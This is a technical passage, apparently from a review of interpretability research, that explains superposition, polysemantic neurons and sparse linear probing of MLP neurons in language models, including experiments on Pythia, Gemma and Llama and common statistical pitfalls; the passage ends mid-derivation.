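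Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. The first feature activates the neurons by (0.71, 0.71) and the second by (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The sum of the two activations recovers the first feature, and their difference recovers the second. This layer has a rotated basis, meaning that its features line up with axes other than the neurons', and it represents no more features than it has neurons.

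Redundancy means that several neurons represent the same feature. The layer then has more neurons than it needs, and each neuron can have a single clear meaning.

| Arrangement | More features than neurons | Neurons respond to several features | Features use several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | no | no | no |
| Redundancy | no | not necessarily | yes |
| Rotated basis | no | yes | yes |
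| Superposition | yes | at least some do | usually |

If a probe finds that several neurons carry information about a feature, the result is compatible with redundancy, rotation and superposition. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher also has to find the other features those neurons encode and show that the features outnumber the neurons.

### Prediction ensembling is a separate claim

Prediction ensembling is Lad and colleagues' hypothesis that many components, including neurons, each contribute partially to the next-token prediction. It differs from superposition, in which the same neurons represent many features.

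Ensembling can occur without superposition. Suppose ten neurons each make "-ing" tokens more likely after a different cue and have no other role. The model adds up their contributions, but no two unrelated features share a neuron.

Superposition can also occur without ensembling. A gated neuron, whose activation can be strongly negative, could represent two features with the code $W = [1, -1]$. Positive activations might represent French text and make " Paris" more likely, while negative activations might represent legal text and make " plaintiff" more likely. The two features share a neuron, but no other neuron contributes to the prediction of either token.

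A real layer may well do both. Neurons that vote for "-ing" in one combination could vote for unrelated tokens in others.

### Computing with shared neurons

MLP layers compute new features as well as storing them. Computing them is harder in superposition because the nonlinearity acts on neurons that already contain a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature: $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A model with three features and six neurons learned this solution. They then trained a model with 100 features and 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron still handled one feature, but when they were sparse, features shared neurons and the model computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

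Many of the shared neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron seems to have one clear meaning at its highest activations, and the other features appear only at lower activations. Researchers have reported the same pattern for neurons in language models.

One of the smaller models contained a mechanism for limiting interference between features that share a neuron. A neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½ and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When the second feature is −1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. When the first feature is 1, it adds the correct 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero, so interpreting either neuron requires knowing about the other.

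*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the more general task of computing, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. To check a pair, it averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both features. Other features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the average stays close to the right answer. Because each neuron contributes to many of these averages, the construction combines superposition with a kind of ensembling.

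For a fixed error and a fixed number of features present at once, the number of neurons in this construction grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. But Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, this factor alone is about 25 billion. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues requires a width that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features, although their abstract gives an exponent of two-thirds.

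They also prove that a linear map can read all these pairs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe can therefore find a conjunction, such as "the text is French and about law", in a layer that never learned to compute it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how far such compression can go. Their argument counts possible tasks. Consider a network that, with the right weights, can compute any ordered list of *n* pairwise conjunctions. The same *n* conjunctions can appear in *n*! orders, and specifying one order takes about $n\log n$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of *m* neurons has on the order of $m^2$ weights, each holding a fixed number of bits. Ignoring constants, this gives

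$$m \gtrsim \sqrt{n\log n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \lesssim \frac{m^2}{\log m}$$

By contrast, storing *n* sparse features can take as few as about log *n* neurons. Adler and Shavit also built a network that computes the conjunctions exactly with about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons, so their lower limit is nearly tight. The limit applies to a network design that must handle every task in the family. A network for one task may need fewer neurons, so the construction of Hänni and colleagues can go below the limit without contradicting it.

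Whether ordinary training produces such solutions depends on the set-up. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes inputs to shared channels for particular outputs, later appeared in the small trained networks studied in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025).

Shi and colleagues recount the case of a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues found that it made smaller errors than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the target also mixed the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

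Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the unmixed task. Under squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network spread all 100 features over its neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons switched the output to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is a clear trained example of a group code, but whether it appeared depended on a small change in the objective. Language models train on a different objective, the log probability of the next token.

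Interference can also affect the weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer. Some of a neuron's small effects on token logits may also be by-products of shared directions and serve no useful role, so logit effects need to be interpreted with caution.

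### Recurring neurons in larger models

If features compete for neurons, more of them should be able to have their own neuron in a larger model. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for this by comparing models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. They called a pair of neurons Rosetta neurons only if each was the other's closest match. Gurnee and colleagues found their universal neurons in models that differed only in random seed, but the models compared here also differ in architecture and training data.

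The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

*N* is the average number of neurons in the two models, and the exponent *α* was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. The fits covered language models with roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and vision models gave similar exponents. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend with size, so the matching procedure doesn't create the growth by itself. The method also doesn't subtract chance correlation, which rules out the artefact that might explain the falling share of universal neurons in GPT-2.

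Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues measured the kurtosis of each neuron's alignment with the token vectors, subtracting 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. In Pythia, the average for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared one feature. The share of neurons whose images did rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

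Rosetta neurons were also more active on code and mathematics in larger Pythia models, even though all Pythia models were trained on the same data. Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of targets found, was 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. They chose this example to illustrate selectivity, so it doesn't represent the average Rosetta neuron, but it shows that one neuron in a model of this size can encode a fairly specific feature almost perfectly.

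To explain the power law, they treat training as the division of a budget. The feature ranked *r* has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with *β* above 1. Its isolation $s_r$ compares the feature's contribution to its best neuron with the contribution of everything else on that neuron. The network maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since making an already clean neuron cleaner helps little. At the optimum, an extra unit of isolation gives the same benefit for every feature that receives any. This gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ up to a cut-off rank $r_0$ and zero beyond it. The total isolation grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cut-off grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. As the network grows, features ranked above the cut-off become cleaner, while the many features below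 it stay mixed. Values of $1/\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to *β* between about 1.4 and 2.

This account fits the data, but it assumes that the remaining features are in superposition, so the fit isn't independent evidence of superposition. Low kurtosis is also weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic, because some neurons, such as entropy neurons and partition neurons, have definite roles without favouring a small set of tokens. The experiments do establish that neurons with a sharp, recurring meaning grow in number but shrink as a share of the total.

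### Rival explanations of polysemantic neurons

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The main evidence for it is the existence of polysemantic neurons, which could have other causes.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when the network has room to give each feature its own neuron. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can make one neuron represent several features more strongly than other neurons do. Regularisation that favours sparse activity, or noise during training, can then keep those features on the same neuron even though other neurons are free. Neurons may also be polysemantic because the directions that represent features are rotated relative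 to the neurons, although the nonlinearity of MLP layers somewhat favours features that line up with neurons.

Researchers often judge a neuron by the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in a model produced coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as its neurons did. A neuron's apparent meaning, or apparent mixture of meanings, can therefore be an artefact of looking at a few extreme cases. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained language model.

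The direct test would be to recover more features from a layer than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues came close when they found that a few neurons together identify compound words such as "social security", although each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. They didn't try to count the features. Sparse autoencoders, which learn large sets of directions from a model's activations, have produced millions of candidate features. But researchers choose the size of the set, and several directions may describe the same feature. Some properties may not correspond to single directions. In some models, for example, the days of the week form a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and it is unclear how many features that should count as.

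Features are easier to count at the output, if each token is treated as one. GPT-2 Small has far more token vectors than its residual stream has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Liu and colleagues, whose work is also in the survey by Shi and colleagues, take this approach. They use a toy model to derive that interference should make a model's loss fall in proportion to $1/m$, where *m* is the width of the stream. Across open language models they found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This supports superposition in the unembedding, but they didn't measure the layers before it, where the MLP neurons are.

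Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each token, so extra neurons require less computation and there is less reason for features to share them. Testing this prediction could help distinguish superposition from rival explanations, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of it.

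## Linear probes on one neuron and on several

If features share neurons, reading one feature should often take several of them. Researchers use linear probes to measure how many.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

To find neurons that detect French, for example, a researcher collects passages in several languages and labels each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it isn't. She runs the model on every passage and saves the activations of one MLP layer. The token at which she reads them depends on the property she is studying. For a two-token phrase, she reads them at the second token, and for a property of the next token, at the token before it. For a property of a whole passage, researchers usually average each neuron's activation over all the tokens. Averaging hides some detail, since a neuron that responds only to French nouns can still score well as a detector of French.

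The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations $a_u$ into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_u w_u a_u)}}$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w_u$ and the offset *b* that give the training labels the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the loss $L(w,b)=-\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid a_i)$ over the training examples *i*. The probe classifies a passage as French if the probability of French exceeds one half. With a single neuron, this is a cut-off on that neuron's activation.

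The researcher then scores the probe on passages that she held back. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when one class is rare. If 100 of 1,000 test passages are French, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Suppose a better probe picks out 120 passages, of which 80 really are French. Its accuracy is 94%, which hardly looks like an improvement. Its precision, the share of picks that are correct, is 67%, and its recall, the share of French passages found, is 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

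$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Here it is 0.73, while the probe that always answers "no" finds nothing and scores 0.

Precision and recall can also suggest what a neuron responds to. When Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia-6.9B for a neuron that detects passive verbs, they found one with high recall and low precision. It was active on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. A neuron from their search for verbs in general had high precision and low recall, because it responded mainly to infinitives and not to passive verbs. Neither neuron's activity matches a standard grammatical category.

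### Choosing the neurons

A k-sparse probe is the same logistic regression with at most *k* nonzero weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;L(w,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Fitting the weights for a given group of neurons is easy, but finding the best group is hard, because a layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons and therefore about 733 billion groups of three. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Taking the *k* neurons with the best individual scores can miss the best group, since those neurons may all carry the same information.

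Researchers therefore use shortcuts. The fastest is to compare each neuron's average activation on positive and negative examples and keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences. Another is to rank neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. This method also gives high scores to neurons with patterns that a linear probe can't use, such as middling values on French text and very high or very low values on all other text.

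Other methods consider the neurons together. One is to fit a probe to the whole layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, and keep the neurons with the largest weights:

$$L(w,b)+\lambda_1\sum_u|w_u|+\lambda_2\sum_u w_u^2$$

With only the first penalty, known as L1, most weights shrink to exactly zero. But when neurons duplicate each other, which of them keep weight is arbitrary. If two neurons are identical, a weight of 2 on one gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on each, and the L1 penalty is 2 either way. The squared penalty is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so adding it favours spreading the weight. Using both penalties is called the elastic net.

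Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and refits, repeating until one neuron is left. This yields probes for many values of *k*. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best group of *k* neurons and can prove that the group is optimal, but it is practical only for small *k*.

Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods on the Pythia models. The table gives each method's running time and its average F1 on held-out text, using the best layer for each model and feature.

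| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

Adding neurons improves a probe only modestly when the first neuron is well chosen. When neurons are selected by difference of means, F1 rises from 0.83 with one neuron to 0.89 with eight. F1 rises three times as much when neurons are chosen at random, but eight random neurons still do worse than one well-chosen neuron.

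The choice of method matters less than whether the probe uses one neuron or eight. L1 weights do worst of the four real methods at *k* = 1 and best at *k* = 8, probably because they account for overlap between neurons. Optimal sparse probing was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Gurnee and colleagues, to save time, gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means and stopped it after a minute.

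### An earlier search in BERT

Before these experiments, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest sufficient group of neurons in BERT, which fills in missing words, and in three other models of its time (*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*). They used "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output, so their results concern something closer to the residual stream than to MLP neurons.

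They first fitted an elastic-net probe to all 9,984 coordinates of BERT's layers and ranked the coordinates by weight. Then they refitted the probe on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy came within about half a percentage point of the full probe's. For parts of speech, 400 coordinates were enough, giving 95.9% accuracy compared with 96.0% for the full set. Labelling each word's syntactic role, a harder task, took 1,500. A smaller model called T-ELMo needed 2,365 of its 7,168 coordinates for that task, or a third.

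These numbers depend heavily on how much loss is allowed. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about two points, BERT needed only 250 coordinates for parts of speech and about 700 for syntax. Each task also has many labels, and distinguishing dozens of word classes should take more neurons than answering a yes-or-no question.

A further test better shows how widely the information is spread. Durrani and colleagues kept the original probe but set 80% of its inputs to zero. On parts of speech, accuracy was 90% with the top fifth of BERT's coordinates and 28% with a random fifth. On syntax, the figures were 75% and 71%, so almost any large group of coordinates would work nearly as well.

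### Seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues studied much smaller groups of neurons. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features in ten categories. The categories included the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and facts about people. For each feature and layer, they used adaptive thresholding to reduce *k*, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1.

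Phrases such as "social security" gave the clearest case of a group code. The model receives this phrase as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from either word. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected up to 2,000 short passages that end in the phrase. They also collected up to 4,000 passages in which a different word follows the first word, and up to 4,000 in which a different word comes before the second.

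On these examples, many single neurons separated the phrase from its near misses almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Testing only the original examples would therefore have made the encoding look localised. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations don't reveal this, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

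For "social security", they picked three neurons from one layer. Each neuron is more active on the phrase than on either word without the other, but is even more active on some unrelated inputs. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Inputs that strongly activate one of the three evidently tend not to activate the other two.

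Codes that share neurons between features tend to fail when two features are present together. Two-token phrases suit such codes because only one can end at any given position.

A probe might also need several neurons because the features don't line up with individual neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in four early layers of Pythia-1B by random matrices, then compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best random directions. The neurons predicted the phrases better, so the features are at least partly aligned with individual neurons. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but many others also scored well. As the number of neurons in the probe (*k*) increased, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the value of *k* where this happens may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

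They also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. Imagine *n* features that never occur together, stored as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius *α*. A ReLU with bias *b* recovers them exactly if

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$$

As the number of features rises from five to 100, $\alpha^2$ rises from 1.4 to about 507 and *b* falls from −0.4 to about −506. Storing more features thus requires larger weights and more negative biases. In all seven models, this combination was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the formula describes storage in a space without neurons of its own, and other causes could produce the same weights.

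### Neurons for French and for Go

In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost exclusively in French text, in code in the Go language or in patent documents. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron in Pythia-1B responds to it only in Go. These findings fit their suspicion that properties of a whole passage, such as its language, would be important enough to have their own neurons.

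They then fixed single neurons at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and had almost no effect on the loss for other languages. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, the increase was 0.2%. A neuron can therefore detect French very well even when the model barely depends on it.

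Even these neurons have exceptions. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, and many code neurons are inactive inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of ordinary length contains it.

Probes on small groups of neurons detected some properties poorly. For example, they did poorly at telling true statements of fact from false ones, and accuracy kept rising as neurons were added, until it reached 90% with about 1,024. Gurnee and colleagues think the large probe picked up signs of an unexpected continuation rather than falsehood itself. Prefixes and suffixes of the current token were also not sparsely encoded, probably because the token's own vector already contains this information.

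Larger models encoded features in fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from single neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and the smallest models used the fewest neurons for some simple properties of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can represent rarer features that smaller ones leave out, and that they can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

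Nearly every feature probed in this study is a property of text the model has already read. Gurnee and colleagues mention predicting properties of the output, such as whether the next token is a verb, only as future work. Their suffix test concerns the current token rather than the next one. The results show that both single neurons and groups of neurons encode features in MLP layers, but not which kind of encoding the model uses for its predictions.

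### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models give similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran 113 yes-or-no tasks on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The tasks included sentiment, factual recall, code and toxicity. Because these models have gated neurons, the researchers treated positive and negative activations as separate neurons. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

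| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |

A probe on one neuron again achieves most of the score, and adding 15 more neurons raises it by about four points. The absolute scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test examples.

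Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the phrase experiment with 1,500 two-word phrases and the same kind of near misses. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89 for one neuron and at least 0.98 for eight. They then looked up the text that most strongly activates the best single neuron for each phrase. It contained the phrase 0.0% of the time in Gemma 3 4B and 0.6% of the time in Qwen 3 4B. So a neuron can detect a phrase well in a probing dataset even though other text activates it more strongly.

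Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, was an exception, with a rate of 20.1% for neurons in the blocks it switches on selectively. This fits the prediction of Elhage and colleagues that such models have less need to share neurons, but the support is weak because each layer has about 90,000 of these neurons to choose from, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B.

### Negative examples that are too easy

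The phrase experiments show how much a probe's score depends on the negative examples. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron that responds specifically to politicians. If her negative examples are all random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. If they are all names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well, so she needs both kinds of negative examples.

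Even then, rare cases can have little effect on a probe's score. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of all its activations. Most of the others were section headings, which had hardly affected the score because they are so rare among random tokens. Researchers can catch such cases by running the model on a large body of unselected text and examining what else activates the chosen neurons.

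### Accidents of the sample and memorised words

Choosing from thousands of neurons also makes it easy to find one that fits the label by chance. If a layer has 16,384 neurons that vary independently and are unrelated to the label, the best one will still have a correlation of about 0.3 with the label across 200 training examples. With 20,000 examples, the correlation falls to about 0.03.

Held-out text protects against this only if the researcher didn't use it to choose the neurons, the layer or *k*. She should choose the layer and *k* on a third set of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of the procedure for learned features rather than neurons. It sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on part of the training data and checks it on the rest. It selects the features again in each round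 and removes duplicate texts, including test texts that also appear in the training data.

To compare a group of neurons with its best member, the researcher should pick both using the training data. Picking either one from several candidates by its test score would give it an unfair advantage.

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. If "table" is always a noun in the data, a probe with enough capacity can learn that the vector for "table" means "noun" without finding a feature that nouns share. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect this. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which the probe can predict only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

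Durrani and colleagues found that selectivity for parts of speech in BERT was 14 points with all 9,984 coordinates and 32 points with the best 400, at nearly the same accuracy. A probe's success is therefore more informative when the probe is limited to a few neurons. A large group's advantage over a single neuron may partly reflect the probe's greater capacity to memorise. Running the control task at each group size measures this effect.

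### The quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe

Many studies rank neurons with a probe and then use the same probe to judge the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, since a strong probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons. They studied multilingual BERT and, like Durrani and colleagues, counted each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron.

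They ranked neurons in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by a probe that models each activation as a bell curve, and by differences between class means, which requires no probe. They then tested each ranking, along with reversed and random versions, with both probes in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

Every proper ranking beat the random one, and every reversed ranking lost to it, in only about half of these. In many others, the bell-curve probe did better with random or even deliberately bad neurons than the linear probe did with the neurons it ranked highest. In still others, the bell-curve probe failed and the reverse happened. The bell-curve probe also had lower selectivity, so part of its success came from memorising. Comparing rankings with the same probe, and preferably repeating the comparison with other probes, avoids this problem.

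### A group that works is not the only one

Even a sound ranking doesn't identify *the* neurons for a feature. *H-Neurons* (2025) used an L1 probe to find neurons that distinguish hallucinated answers from faithful ones in six language models, and usually selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. The probes picked groups of four to ten neurons out of 348,160. Their AUC was 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on general web questions.

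Cavus and colleagues then tested whether these neurons were uniquely informative. Of the 22 that the probes selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they resampled the training data and repeated the search, two selections typically shared between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. Replacing the L1 penalty with the squared one left at most a quarter of the original neurons among the top choices. The hallucination signal can therefore be read from many different small sets of neurons. Researchers who claim that certain neurons jointly encode a prediction should run similar checks, or at least acknowledge that other groups might work equally well.

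### Information the model encodes and information it uses

None of these precautions shows that the model uses the neurons a probe selects. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether it does by changing the top-ranked neurons and observing which words the model produced. A change was successful only if it altered the property in question and nothing else, for example by turning "makes" into "made".

Setting neurons to zero had little effect on the output. In one layer, about 400 of the 768 neurons could usually be zeroed without changing it. Shifting neurons towards their average values for another label had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons caused errors in 49% of cases, and in 37% of all cases the word stayed the same except for its gender. Zeroing the same 50 caused errors in 1% of cases and never changed only the gender. If removing neurons has no effect, that is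 therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use them.

Of the three rankings Antverg and Belinkov compared, the one by differences of means usually did worst in probing. In tests on the model's output, it was mostly the best and needed the fewest neurons. The neurons that give a probe its highest score can therefore differ from those that most affect the model's predictions.

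## Why a group can predict better than its best neuron

A probe on several neurons can beat a probe on the best of them for at least five reasons, which have different implications for what each neuron encodes. In all the examples below, half of the contexts continue with an "-ing" token (the positives) and half don't (the negatives), so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

### Averaging out noise

A neuron that is more active on average before "-ing" tokens will still vary a lot from one such context to the next. Neuroscientists use the word "noise" for the variation in a brain cell's responses to the same stimulus. A language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, but noise needn't be random. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) also count interference from unrelated activity as noise,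 even if it is fully deterministic. For a probe, noise is the variation among contexts with the same label. A polysemantic neuron is noisy because it also responds to features unrelated to the label.

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the two class means differ by *δ*. The best cut-off lies halfway between the means and gives an accuracy of Φ(*δ*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. For *δ* = 1, the accuracy is 69%.

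Now add up the activations of *k* such neurons. The class means of the sum differ by *kδ*. Its variance within a class is $k[1+(k-1)\rho]$, where *ρ* is the noise correlation, the correlation between any two of the neurons within a class. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives the squared separation:

$$d'^2=\frac{k\,\delta^2}{1+(k-1)\rho},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi(d'/2)$$

| Neurons (δ = 1) | Accuracy, ρ = 0 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.3 |
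|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 77% |
| 16 | 98% | 80% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 81.5% |

With independent noise, enough weak neurons make an almost perfect group. With a correlation of 0.3, $d'^2$ can't exceed $\delta^2/\rho$, or about 3.3, which limits accuracy to about 82% however many neurons are in the group. Even weak correlations matter in large groups. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give an example with a correlation of 0.1, which is typical of neurons in the cortex and retina. There, 100 neurons reach a $d'^2$ of 9, instead of the 100 they would reach with independent noise, and 1,000 neurons reach only 10.

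Whether two neurons are redundant depends on how correlated they are within each class. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes two variables that are both two standard deviations higher in one class than in the other, but whose noise within each class is independent. Their correlation over the whole dataset is 0.5, which makes them look partly redundant, but using both instead of one raises accuracy from 84% to 92%. If their noise were perfectly correlated, the second variable would add nothing. A correlation between two neurons over mixed text is therefore poor evidence that one of them is unnecessary.

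Prediction ensembling most directly suggests averaging as the mechanism. Lad and colleagues compare the ensemble to a vote among many small subnetworks. They also think GPT-2 is especially redundant because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off. The benefit of such a vote depends on the noise correlation. All the neurons in a layer read the same residual stream, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

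### Coverage and disambiguation

A group can also predict better through coverage, where each neuron detects part of the positives without noise. Suppose four neurons each fire on a different quarter of the positives and never on the negatives. One might fire before verbs of motion such as "running", and another before verbs of speech such as "shouting". Each neuron alone classifies all the negatives correctly but only a quarter of the positives, for an accuracy of 62.5%. Each additional neuron adds 12.5 points, so all four together reach 100%. The probe needs a group here only because the label is broad, and one neuron would have been enough if the label had covered only verbs of motion.

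Recordings from the mouse visual cortex fit this pattern. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports that a neuron adds the most information to a group when its responses differ from those of the other neurons and its noise is uncorrelated with theirs.

Disambiguation solves the opposite problem, neurons that fire too often. Suppose neuron A fires for feature *f₁* or *f₂*, and neuron B fires for *f₁* or *f₃*. Positives and negatives are equally common. All the positives have *f₁*, half of the negatives have *f₂*, and the other half have *f₃*. Neuron A fires on every positive but also on half of the negatives, so its accuracy is 75%, and so is B's. A probe that requires both neurons to fire is always right. The three neurons that together identify "social security" work this way.

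Precision and recall help distinguish the two cases. Each coverage neuron has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, while A and B each have a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high precision with low recall as a possible sign that a neuron represents something narrower than the label. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader.

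The distinction also depends on which class the researcher is looking for. The context has *f₃* when A is silent and *f₂* when B is silent. If the researcher were looking for the negatives instead, the two neurons' silences would together cover them, so the same pair would be an example of coverage.

### Cancelling noise

A neuron can also improve a prediction without carrying any information about the label. Suppose neuron 1 is more active before "-ing" tokens, with *δ* = 1, but is also more active in informal text. Neuron 2 responds only to informality, which is equally common in both classes. Alone, neuron 1 predicts the label with 69% accuracy and neuron 2 with 50%. If informality is the only noise in neuron 1, subtracting neuron 2's activity removes that noise and raises the accuracy to 100%.

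For two neurons with separations *δ₁* and *δ₂*, the best linear probe has

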